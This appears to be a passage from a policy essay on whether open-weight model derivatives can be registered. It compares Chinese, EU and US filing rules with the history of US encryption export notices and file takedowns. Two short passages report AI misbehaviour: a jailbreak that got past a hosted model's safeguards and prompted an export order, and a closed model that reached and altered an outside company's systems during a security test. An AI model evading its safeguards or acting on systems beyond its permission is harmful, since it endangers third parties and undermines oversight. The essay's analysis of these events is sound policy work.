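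Most organisations on the lists are easy to find. Sabio's examples of registered apps include a ride-hailing firm's customer service agent, a news agency's dictionary and a hospital's wellbeing app. A pseudonymous hobbyist would have trouble even applying, since a typical registration package includes a business licence.

### Fine-tuned open models behind Chinese services

The lighter route is open only to apps that directly call a filed model's capabilities through an API (an interface to a model running elsewhere) or by other means. A fine-tuned copy of Qwen differs from the model Alibaba filed, so a company that offers one to the public probably needs its own full filing.

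Sabio thinks full filing becomes more likely if a company fine-tunes or otherwise changes the weights, uses LoRA to create a distinct model, or merges or distils models. Sabio's firm, AppInChina, helps foreign companies with these procedures and so has some interest in a broad reading of the rules, but this one fits the regulator's wording. Tech Jacks Solutions says only companies that developed or "significantly" modified the model need full filing. Neither gives a figure for how much change requires it, and Sabio advises companies to ask their local office.

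The filing duty is less clear when a company installs an open model on its own servers without changing it. Sabio says this requires full filing as well. *China’s AI Landscape*, a newsletter that compiles data on the filings, groups unmodified local copies with services that use an API. The words "other means" could cover a local copy, and officials who had already reviewed the same weights would learn little from a second review. But the company running the copy controls the filters around it, which are a large part of what officials test.

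The two routes give companies a reason to avoid making derivatives, or to keep quiet about them. A firm whose chatbot calls Alibaba's hosted Qwen can register locally, while a firm that spends $10 fine-tuning its own copy faces months of national review, even if the two chatbots are nearly identical. One common mistake Sabio lists is describing a product as direct API use when the company has fine-tuned the model. Officials with only a test account would have to detect the fine-tuning from the chatbot's answers.

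A fine-tuner who files honestly has a different problem. The application covers training data, and someone who started from Qwen doesn't know what Alibaba trained it on. A cross-reference to the base model's own filing would deal with much of this. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), an internal form for AI projects on campus, does just that. Anyone who has fine-tuned a pretrained model enters the base's name and website, whether it is domestic or foreign, whether it was free or came through a commercial deal, and its filing number if it has one. The form also covers projects that are still in testing or that only researchers use. It has no legal force outside the university, but it shows that recording a derivative's parent takes only a few boxes. (It has room for one parent, so a merge would still not fit.)

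### Publishing weights without a service

Uploading weights probably does not by itself trigger a filing requirement in China. Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes organisations that develop or apply generative AI without providing services to the domestic public, according to a translation by the newsletter Pekingnology. Uploading a fine-tune to ModelScope gives people a file, and the model produces no output until someone runs it.

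China's rules on deep synthesis, an older legal category that largely overlaps with generative AI, require algorithm filings from "technical supporters" as well as service providers. Baidu made its second ERNIE filing as a technical supporter. An official could argue that a developer who publishes weights supports every service built on them and so must file. That reading seems too broad for an uploader who has no contract with those services and may not know they exist.

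Three of the services filed in September and October 2026 run on the user's own phone, with the weights stored there, so a model can count as a service rather than a file wherever it runs. It seems to be enough that a company offers the service to the public and is responsible for it.

The makers of popular Chinese base models may be on the register anyway because they also run chat services, as DeepSeek does. So officials may know a good deal about a base model but have no record of the thousands of models others have made from it.

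### The EU's notification and its database

In the EU, the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, or of learning that it will. The deadline can therefore fall well before release. If the provider fails to notify it, the Commission can on its own initiative designate the model as one with systemic risk.

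Under the AI Act, providers that publish a model's weights under a free and open licence do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or give information to companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. This open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Derivatives almost never require notification. The modifier must first become a provider under the one-third test, and total training compute must then reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The cheapest way to meet both conditions is to start from a base model trained with 7.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and add just over a third as much, or about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which would cost about $5.2 million at the prices assumed earlier. No downstream modifier appears to have notified the Commission. Since August 2026, a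 provider that fails to give a required notification has risked a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines leave out nearly all fine-tuners, although people had expected the EU to cover more of them. In *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down*, Bertuzzi (2024) cited a passage in the Act's preamble that limits a modifier's obligations to the modification, and took it to mean that anyone who altered a model would have some obligations, in proportion to the change. Bertuzzi doubted that the Commission's AI Office could monitor so many fine-tuners. It might instead check samples, or investigate when something went wrong. The guidelines avoided this difficulty by covering so few fine-tuners.

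The EU's other register is a database of high-risk AI systems. Providers of systems for listed uses such as recruitment will have to register them before putting them on the market, and public authorities will have to register their use of them. These duties apply regardless of the model's size, and an open-source licence does not exempt a high-risk system. A recruitment tool built on a model fine-tuned for $10 would have to be registered. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed the high-risk rules for these uses to 2 December 2027, so the database has little effect until then.

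Even a full database would contain little information about where models come from. An entry covers the provider, the system's purpose, the data it takes in and how it works, among other things, but has no separate field for the model the system uses. If someone found a backdoor in a popular base model, officials could not simply search the database for the affected systems.

### State filings in the United States

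The United States has no single place where developers file before releasing a model, as Jernite and colleagues note. Of the laws in force, California's SB 53 comes closest, but it does not create a register of models. A frontier developer must publish a report on its own website before or when it releases a new frontier model. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of models they use internally. Frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days. A large frontier developer that doesn't comply can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

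SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available to others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as a release. This is its biggest difference from the Chinese rules. A company that published the weights of a new frontier model would still have to produce the report even if it ran no service. Someone who then fine-tuned those weights would almost certainly have no duties under the law, since it applies only to developers with frontier-scale computing of their own.

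New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's act and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and requires large frontier developers to file a statement about themselves and their owners with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. This is registration in the ordinary sense, but it will cover only a few large companies, not the people who alter their models. Illinois passed its own frontier-model act in 2026.

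California's Training Data Transparency Act, AB 2013, has no compute threshold. It applies to anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, including by fine-tuning that materially changes the system's performance. The modifier must post a summary of the training data on their website before making the system available to Californians, even for free. Read literally, this covers a hobbyist who spends $10 on a fine-tune, although one could argue that a file of weights alone is not yet a "system or service".

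AB 2013 is a labelling duty, since it requires no filing with the authorities, and it sets no penalty of its own. Jernite and colleagues describe compliance with this kind of state law as often merely formal, and cite OpenAI's summary as an example. If a company with a legal department can publish so little, few pseudonymous uploaders are likely to post anything.

### Federal pre-emption

These state duties might not last. Federal law pre-empts, or overrides, conflicting state law, and the Trump administration wants to remove much of the states' AI legislation. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued over AB 2013 and over Colorado's AI Act, and the Justice Department has intervened in the Colorado case, according to Jernite and colleagues.

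An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the filings remain due unless a court blocks the statutes or Congress overrides them. For light fine-tuners, only the loss of AB 2013 would matter much, because it imposes the only one of these state duties that plausibly applies to them now. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose no duties on them.

### The federal review and its exemption for open weights

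The administration has set up its own voluntary safety review of new frontier models before release. American open-weight models are reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). As of August, the White House had no plans to publish the review framework.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) thinks that the exemption also covers Chinese open models. Outsiders can't check this because no text is public. Many American start-ups fine-tune Chinese base models, and outsiders also can't tell which country these derivatives would belong to. If the exemption covered only American models, that classification would determine whether a start-up's model went to review.

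MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues against the exemption. Meta disclosed in August that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached and altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should excuse it from the checks that apply to Muse Spark 1.1. MacCarthy points out that people can defeat a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning or distillation, in response to the usual objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can strip them out.

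Unlike the owner of a closed model, the publisher of open weights can't cut off a user. That is a reason to review open models before release, while the developer can still change or withhold them. But these reviews would do little to record derivatives, because the government would hold test results for the base model while people went on altering it without telling anyone.

### One fine-tune under each set of rules

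Suppose a small firm fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for $10. It can either only publish the file or run the model as a public chatbot.

| Rules | If the firm only publishes the file | If it runs a public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI filing | Probably nothing | Probably a full filing, approved before launch |
| EU, systemic-risk notification | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU, high-risk database | Nothing | Nothing for ordinary chat; an entry from December 2027 if it is for a high-risk use |
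| California, SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing |
| California, AB 2013 | Possibly a training-data summary on its own website | A training-data summary, if the fine-tuning materially changed performance |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Nothing | Nothing |
| US federal review | Nothing | Nothing |

Offering a fine-tuned model as a service greatly affects whether registration or filing duties apply in China, and will have some effect in the EU once the high-risk rules apply. It has no effect under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's notification rule, because the fine-tune is too small to be covered. Publishing a model's weights can trigger the duties under those rules, but only if the model is very large, and usually only for the company that trained it.

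AB 2013 may apply even to a small derivative that exists only as a file, but it requires very little information, and none of it goes to an authority. So none of these rules gives an authority a record of an ordinary derivative that someone has only published.

### Proposals for a model register

The most detailed Western proposal would do little to change this. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024) recommends national registers of frontier models, without licensing or mandatory safety standards. Developers would register models before deployment and confirm or update their entries twice a year. Each entry would include the model's size, its training data, whether it is open source, and the computing power used for training, retraining and later adjustments.

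The threshold for inclusion is above the models of 2024, which excludes nearly all derivatives made at the time and probably most later ones, depending on how inherited compute counts toward the threshold. Developers could also group models into families and keep full details only for the most capable members. This would save Alibaba from describing every variant of Qwen, but it would not suit 170,000 derivatives made by people outside the company well.

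The proposed enforcement plan is more promising for derivatives than the proposed threshold. Besides fining developers a percentage of turnover, the government would require third parties who use frontier models to check that the models are registered. A business that wanted to run a stranger's fine-tune would then have a reason to ask where it came from. But the business would also need to know whether the base model's entry covers the fine-tune. If so, the register would contain no record of the fine-tune itself; otherwise, its creator would have to file, which few hobbyists would do.

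Hacker and Holweg's proposed database, by contrast, would list modifications along with the original models.

Debate in China has moved on to regulating the weights themselves. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Developers of basic open-source technology would file with a regulator, frontier technology would face a security assessment and export controls, and developers would in principle keep the most sensitive technology closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to forbid the release of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

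None of this is law, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. But Chen's lowest tier would depart from the present rules by requiring a filing for open-source technology whether or not anyone offered it as a service, and it would then have to address derivative models.

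## US encryption export controls and the notice rules that replaced them

Between 2000 and 2021, the United States required people who posted strong encryption source code on the internet to tell the government where they had posted it. This rule is the nearest precedent for registering open-weight derivatives, which also spread as free files that anyone can alter. It replaced a much stricter system that treated encryption software as a weapon.

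### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Its main users were once armies, diplomats and spies, and the State Department kept it on the Munitions List with tanks and missiles. A company that wanted to sell encryption software abroad needed a licence for each export. Every business that made or exported items on the list also had to register with the department, even if it sold only at home, but people who made such items purely for research were exempt. Registration identified the makers but did not permit them to export anything; the licence determined what they could send and to whom. Anyone who deliberately broke the rules risked ten years in prison and a $1 million fine.

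By the early 1990s, software companies wanted to put encryption into ordinary programs. In 1992 the government agreed to quickly approve exports of mass-market software that used certain ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. A 128-bit key has 2<sup>88</sup> times as many, or about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> times, which is far too many to search by trial and error.

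Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, therefore produced a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key by trying keys for eight days on about 120 workstations and a couple of larger machines.

### PGP

The licensing system was designed for businesses that shipped products. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote a free program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) that let ordinary people encrypt their email. In June 1991 he gave it to friends, one of whom uploaded it to American bulletin boards and internet discussion groups, and copies reached other countries almost immediately.

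PGP soon had foreign derivatives. Volunteers in Europe and New Zealand took over much of the programming, and two of them released version 2.0 from Amsterdam and Auckland in September 1992. US export law did not apply to a New Zealander publishing a program from New Zealand, and Americans could legally download the improved version.

Customs investigators began looking into Zimmermann in early 1993. The legal question was whether allowing a program to be posted on a network that foreigners can access counts as exporting it, and no court ever ruled on it. Federal prosecutors closed the investigation in January 1996 without charging anyone or giving a reason. By then people around the world were using PGP, and a conviction would not have removed the copies they already had.

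PGP's makers also found a legal way to export it. When the Commerce Department took over most encryption controls, its rules did not cover printed source code, although the department kept the option of controlling printed pages that a computer could easily scan. The company that Zimmermann had founded would have needed a licence to export the source code of PGP 5.0 on a disk, so in 1997 it printed the code as a set of books, over 6,000 pages in all. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and published a working international version. They estimated that about 70 people spent more than 1,000 hours in total on the work.

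Printing software in books to export it is practical only up to about 6,000 pages. The 8-billion-parameter model used as an example earlier takes up 16 GB, which would fill several million pages at 3,000 characters per page. But a published model can be exported without being printed.

### From licences to liberalisation

The US government moved civilian encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's own list on 6 December 1996, according to *Encryption Export Controls* (2010), a rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Exporters still needed a licence for every country except Canada. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products more easily if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain users' keys. The government dropped that condition at the end of 1998.

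The major change came on 14 January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any strength to businesses and individuals, normally after a single technical review. (The bureau was renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2002.) Companies could also export widely sold retail products to foreign governments. The government said its new policy rested on reviewing products before sale, getting reports after export, and checking sales of strong encryption to foreign governments.

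Competition was a large part of the reason. European governments were preparing to let encryption move freely among themselves and some friendly countries, and the bureau promised to respond if that put American exporters at a disadvantage. It did so in October 2000 with a second set of *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which removed the 30-day wait for exports to the EU and eight other countries. By then the government was also defending free-speech lawsuits by Daniel Bernstein, Philip Karn and Peter Junger over encryption code.

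### What the controls achieved

The availability of foreign encryption products was the critics' best evidence that the controls had failed. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), Lance Hoffman of George Washington University, David Balenson and colleagues counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used ciphers much stronger than the export limit. Balenson's employer, Network Associates, had an interest in the result because it owned PGP and wanted to sell it abroad. But anyone could look up the products, and the government had no competing list to refute the count.

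Bruce Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016). They found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. About a third of the foreign products were open source. Schneier and colleagues argued against proposals to make American companies build police access into their products, because users could easily switch to a foreign one.

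The two surveys collected their lists differently, so their counts of 805 and 546 foreign encryption products don't show a decline. Neither count measures how many people used the products, because a product with 50 customers counts the same as a web browser with 50 million.

That gap also allows the opposite reading, that the controls had a large effect for about a decade. Most people used whatever encryption came with their browser or office software, and the companies that made those programs obeyed the law. IBM's Lotus division went furthest in accommodating the controls. From 1996 it sold a foreign edition of Notes, its email program, with 64-bit keys, but encrypted 24 bits of each key so that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, could read them and had only the other 40 bits to guess. To an intelligence agency, weak encryption in the programs most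 foreigners used was valuable even if people could download PGP.

The export limits also made ordinary people less safe, because the weak settings protected their passwords and purchases. Many web servers still accepted export-strength keys long after the United States dropped the limits in 2000, because the keys had been kept for old browsers and never switched off. In 2015, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by David Adrian and colleagues, described an attack called Logjam, in which an attacker on the network could trick a modern browser and server into using a 512-bit export key. That length is short for the kind of cipher involved, so the attacker could then break the key. About 8.4% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

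I don't think one has to choose between the two readings, since they describe different people.

 

Large companies with lawyers and foreign sales followed the rules and weakened their products. Individuals who cared about strong encryption got it anyway, from Zimmermann's program or a foreign one. A duty to register open-weight models would probably divide people the same way, and most of those a regulator worries about would ignore it. But registration would do less harm than the 40-bit limit did, because firms could comply without making their models worse.

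### A notice by email

The January 2000 rule treated free source code differently from products. Source code is the form of a program that people write and edit. Programmers were already sharing it on public websites, where exporters could not screen who read it. The bureau said it wrote an exception partly to "take into account the 'open source' approach to software development".

To use the exception, a person who posted encryption source code had to send the Bureau of Export Administration the code's internet address or a copy of the code by the time of export. An email was enough. The poster also had to send a second copy to an official at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. The poster did not have to wait for a reply, and the government did not review the code. The bureau estimated that a notice would take five minutes.

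Someone who posted code also did not have to control who downloaded it. Knowingly sending it to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria was still illegal, but posting it where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it there. The government had in effect accepted that it could not contain published code, and required only notice of where it was posted.

By the definitions used earlier, this was notification rather than full registration, but it resembles what a light register of models would require. Individuals as well as companies had to give notice, even for free files, and there was no size threshold.

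The bureau widened the exception twice. In October 2000 it added compiled programs (the form a computer runs) if they were free and came from eligible source code. At first, a separate provision covered source code whose owner charged royalties on products made from it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) brought all public source code under the same exception.

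### When a modified version needed a new notice

The January 2000 rule required notice only for the "initial export" and exempted people who later used the code. It did not specify whether changes to the code required a new notice, though an active project's code may change every day. Officials seem to have expected notice of changes, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export and Reexport Controls Revisions* (2004) says it removes a requirement to report updates and modifications.

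From 9 December 2004, whether posters had to give notice again depended on how they had first given it. Those who had sent an internet address had to write again only if the address changed, even if they completely rewrote the program. Those who had sent a copy of the code, which hardly anyone with a website would have chosen to do, had to send a new copy whenever they updated or modified its encryption functions.

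Suppose a programmer copied a project's encryption code, changed it and posted the result on a different site. Under the 2004 wording, whoever made the software public had to give notice of the source code's location. On the most natural reading, the programmer had to send a notice even if the original project had sent one years before. The programmer could have cited the 2000 statement that later users of the code were exempt, but republishing code is more than using it.

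A foreign company that built a product abroad from the published code did not need a review, although the product formally remained under US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated explicitly in 2002 that an American company could not use the exception for software that it built with the code and kept private. The company normally had to submit such software for review before exporting it, whereas a published derivative was almost free of controls.

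An address test would be easy to apply to models. Someone who uploads a fine-tune knows its web address, whereas the EU's one-third test requires an estimate of the base model's training compute. Nearly every derivative on Hugging Face has its own page, so each would need its own notice. Merges and quantised copies would count too, regardless of how much had changed.

However, an address gives officials very little information. The notice did not have to name the program the code came from, so officials could not use a list of notices to find which programs shared a flaw. Under the same rule, a model register would not show which derivatives came from a base model with a backdoor. An uploader could also send notice of a harmless model and later replace the file with one stripped of safeguards. Regulators could fix the first problem by requiring one more line in the email to name the base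 model, but fixing the second would mean requiring notices for every update, which the government stopped doing in 2004.

### How many people filed

In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that 680 respondents spent a total of only 2,830 hours a year on its main set of encryption filings, or about four hours each. Notices of public source code, which took five minutes each, were only part of that total, because the filings also included reports that took companies much longer.

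If each notice took five minutes, filing them for 73,000 Qwen derivatives a year would take about 6,100 hours in total, but very little time for each uploader. The emails would noticeably add to the work of an office used to several hundred correspondents, though software could sort most of them if it did not have to check whether their contents were true.

The paperwork estimates don't show what share of the people who owed a notice sent one. Some organisations took the duty seriously. The Apache Software Foundation, for example, which publishes a large amount of free software, told its projects to send notices and kept a public list of the programs concerned. Individuals who published encryption code on their own had no such reminder, and many probably never knew about the rule. There appears to be no known case of the government prosecuting a hobbyist simply for failing to send the notice.

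Failing to send the notice could be a serious offence. Before 2021, code posted online often stayed under export controls until its author sent the notice, according to *BIS eliminates most reporting requirements for open source and mass market encryption*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye. In those cases, an author who skipped the email was exporting controlled software without a licence. The government could keep the notice short because sending it freed authors from a much heavier duty.

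No such duty applies to ordinary open-weight models. An uploader who ignored a request for a notice would lose nothing unless the legislature created a new penalty, or imposed a licensing requirement and exempted uploaders who gave notice. Imposing a licensing requirement just to get people to send an email would be disproportionate.

### The company registration of 2010 to 2016

Companies that sold encryption products still had to undergo reviews and file reports. On 25 June 2010 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the 30-day technical review of each less sensitive product with company registration. It described the change as a move from authorising products to authorising companies. A company answered seven questions online and immediately received a registration number that allowed it to export.

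The questions covered:

- a contact person
- the company itself
- the kinds of product it made
- whether the products used proprietary, unpublished or non-standard encryption
- whether it would export encryption source code
- whether the products contained encryption components from foreign suppliers
- whether it manufactured them outside the United States

The company did not have to register again unless its answers changed. By 1 February each year, it sent the bureau a spreadsheet of the products it had exported, with each product's name, model number, maker, legal classification and type. The bureau therefore had a fairly stable list of companies and a separate list of products that it could update without registering the companies again.

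The government still said it controlled encryption because people abroad could use it to hide hostile or criminal activity from American authorities. The bureau argued that registration would improve security by letting officials concentrate on sensitive products, and that it would save work. It expected the number of twice-yearly sales reports to fall from 400 a year to fewer than 100.

Two features of the rule would suit derivative models. A registrant who didn't know an answer could say so and explain why, and a firm that was not the main producer could mark two of the technical questions "not applicable". A fine-tuner who doesn't know what data Alibaba used to train the base model could do the same. The rule also let other exporters, such as resellers, rely on a producer's registration without filing their own. This worked because a reseller sold the same product the producer had classified.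 It would also work for an exact copy of a registered model, and perhaps for a quantised one, but not for a fine-tune, which is a different product from the one the base model's developer described.

The registration lasted six years. A rule of 20 September 2016 abolished it, according to National Law Review's *BIS Updates EAR to Implement Wassenaar Changes to Encryption Controls and Others*. The bureau moved some of the questions into the annual spreadsheet. It called its encryption changes a "minor relaxation", according to Baker McKenzie's *Commerce Issues Changes to US Encryption Related Export Controls*. Companies were already sending product lists every year, so officials can't have learned much more from a separate company form.

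Until 2016, emailing the notice made public source code eligible for an exception within the export rules. After that, the same email took the code outside the rules altogether (Mondaq, 2016).

### The end of most notices

On 29 March 2021 the bureau removed the notice requirement for most public encryption source code. The rule's official title, as listed in Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security March 29, 2021* (2021), includes "Elimination of Reporting Requirements for Certain Encryption Items". Barnes Richardson's *BIS Eases Encryption Reporting and Self-Classification Requirements* (2021) describes the aim as reducing the burden on industry. Another law firm, Goodwin (2021), called the change a "subtle but important win for free speech".

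The notice is still required for "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means encryption methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has published. According to the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, public source code is outside the export rules if it uses standard encryption, or if it uses non-standard encryption and someone has emailed the notice. The government presumably kept this requirement because it learns something from a notice about an unfamiliar cipher, but not from one about another program that uses a well-known cipher.

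The table shows how the duties changed for a person who posted free source code and for a company that sold less sensitive encryption products abroad.

| Period | Person posting source code | Company selling products abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Until December 1996 | Licence from the State Department | Licence and registration with the State Department; quick approval at 40 bits |
| December 1996 to January 2000 | Licence from Commerce, except for code printed on paper | Licence or review, with limits on key length |
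| January 2000 to June 2010 | Notice of the address, or a copy | Usually a technical review before export; reports afterwards for some products |
| June 2010 to September 2016 | The same notice | Company registration and an annual product list |
| September 2016 to March 2021 | The same notice, which took the code outside the rules | Annual product list |
| Since March 2021 | Nothing for standard encryption; a notice for non-standard | Annual product list, without most mass-market products |

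A critic of model registration could fairly say that the government collected these notices for 21 years and then decided it did not need most of them. Supporters could reasonably reply that a list of web addresses was never very useful, and that by 2021 strong encryption was so common that officials had little reason to track it. Officials might want to trace a dangerous flaw from one model into its derivatives for much longer. But they would need to collect more than an address, and the notice rule gives no evidence that thousands of individuals would supply the extra information.

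### The exclusion for published technology

Today's export rules generally exclude published technology and software. The Commerce Department's regulations count something as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, for example on an open website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links this exclusion to First Amendment values of free access to information.

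The January 2000 rule made encryption an exception to the exclusion for published software. It stated that controlled encryption software remained under the export rules even after publication, and the bureau could demand notices only because of that clause. No equivalent clause covers model weights, and the Diffusion Rule, now withdrawn, left published weights out of its controls. The export rules would therefore have to be amended to cover published weights before they could require notice of open-weight derivatives.

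The exclusion depends on how a developer releases a model. Weights that anyone can download should qualify, but weights that only approved applicants may download, under terms that forbid sharing, probably would not. A fine-tune that a company keeps on its own servers would not qualify either, even if the base model is public, because the company has not published that version.

### The June 2026 order

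On 12 June 2026 the US government used export law against an AI model for the first time. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably tell its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

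David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak (a way past Fable's safeguards) that could help someone operate a cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed the danger, saying the jailbreak was narrow and exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular kind of export. Such a letter takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries including Russia and China, although the order applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

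The main legal question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Commerce's rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user only exchanges text with the model and never sees the weights. Commerce has traditionally not applied these controls to cloud services, and in 2016 it said that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. The department could argue that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation. The essay responds that people can also, with difficulty, work out a program's source code from its compiled form, yet the rules don't treat giving the compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the order on similar grounds.

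The essay also suggests that the exclusion for published software might have helped Anthropic. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic had given the public access to Fable but kept its weights secret. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls, since they are the technology itself. For a hosted model, though, a control on weights would mostly affect the developer's foreign staff, because customers never receive the weights.

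The order in the Anthropic dispute could work only because one company ran the models and could switch them off. Both sides signalled that they wanted a quick settlement, and newer Fable models are now on public sale. With open weights, by contrast, the file that best fits the legal definition is available to everyone, and the exclusion removes it from the rules once it is published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls on open-weight models have to act at other points.

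Other developers released open models within days of the order. On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone run and alter it, and advertised it as free of borders, according to Lawfare. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a derivative of Alibaba's Qwen.

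## Attempts to control software already in circulation

By 2000, nine years after PGP spread abroad, the US government had largely stopped trying to contain published encryption code. Other authorities and owners have since tried to remove other kinds of files from circulation. In the cases below, most recipients known to have responded to a demand took the file down, but it usually stayed easy to find.

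### DeCSS

Film studios scramble DVDs with a system called CSS so that only licensed players can show them. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by pseudonyms worked out how CSS operated. They wrote DeCSS, a program that unscrambles a disc and lets the user copy the film. It appeared online on 6 October.

Lawyers for the film industry sent 66 letters to website operators and internet providers in November, and about 25 of the sites came down, according to the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004). On 27 December the association that licenses CSS sued the operators of every site it could identify that had posted DeCSS or linked to it. By its own count, at least 118 web pages in 11 American states and 11 countries had done so, and about 93 were still up.

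The lawsuit led people to make more copies of the program. Programmers handed out diskettes at the courthouse, printed parts of the code on T-shirts and ran contests for ideas on how to spread it. In January 2000, judges in California and New York issued injunctions barring the defendants from posting the program. The publishers of the hacker magazine *2600* removed it from their website but kept a list of links to other copies and urged readers to "mirror these files". By July, the list had grown to nearly 500 links, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Shawn C. Reimerdes*.

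A list of links does not show how many working copies exist, and Gold, a lawyer for the studios, argued that the defence had never proved how widespread the program was. The New York judge, Lewis Kaplan, was nevertheless troubled by the argument that an injunction would come too late to stop the program from spreading. He made the order permanent and extended it to links, because otherwise defendants could defeat any injunction by getting enough other people to copy the file first.

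The California court reversed the state injunction in 2004 because the trade secret it was meant to protect was probably no longer secret. EFF, a digital rights group that had helped with the defense, said DeCSS had by then been on thousands of websites for years.

### The Liberator gun files

In May 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable pistol. Users downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take down the files for the pistol and nine other firearm components while officials decided whether arms export rules covered them, according to TechRadar's *3D gun blueprints downloaded 100,000 times, US gov orders take down*.

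The group's founder, Cody Wilson, complied but told Forbes that removing all the data from public access "might be an impossible standard", as Motherboard reported. The files were soon on BitTorrent, according to Digital Trends' *3D-printed gun schematics surface on BitTorrent after takedown order*. The ABA Journal reported that people had also posted them outside the United States, beyond the authorities' control. The order closed the best-known source, but only after the files had been downloaded 100,000 times.

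### LLaMA

Meta offered its first LLaMA models in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the forum 4chan. CyberScoop found the model available through several torrents. One user proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page.

People also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. American copyright law protects a host from liability for its users' uploads if it removes them promptly after a valid complaint, so hosts usually comply. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), Meta named one GitHub project, llama-dl, but said that all or most of the copies other users had made of it infringed too. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. Some of these may have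 contained only a way to download the weights, since Meta complained of "facilitating" downloads as well as hosting.

Eleven days after the takedown notice, someone sent GitHub a counter notification arguing that nobody could hold copyright in LLaMA, partly because Meta had trained it on publicly available data (GitHub, *DMCA Counter Notification via Email*, 2023). The host normally has to restore the material within about two weeks of such a reply unless the complainant goes to court. A takedown notice can therefore get a file removed quickly without anyone deciding whether the complaint is right.

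In June two senators complained that the model was available "to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". Meta itself later published the weights of newer models. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) points out that the licence for Llama 3.2 lets users redistribute the model.

### WizardLM-2 and later Microsoft withdrawals

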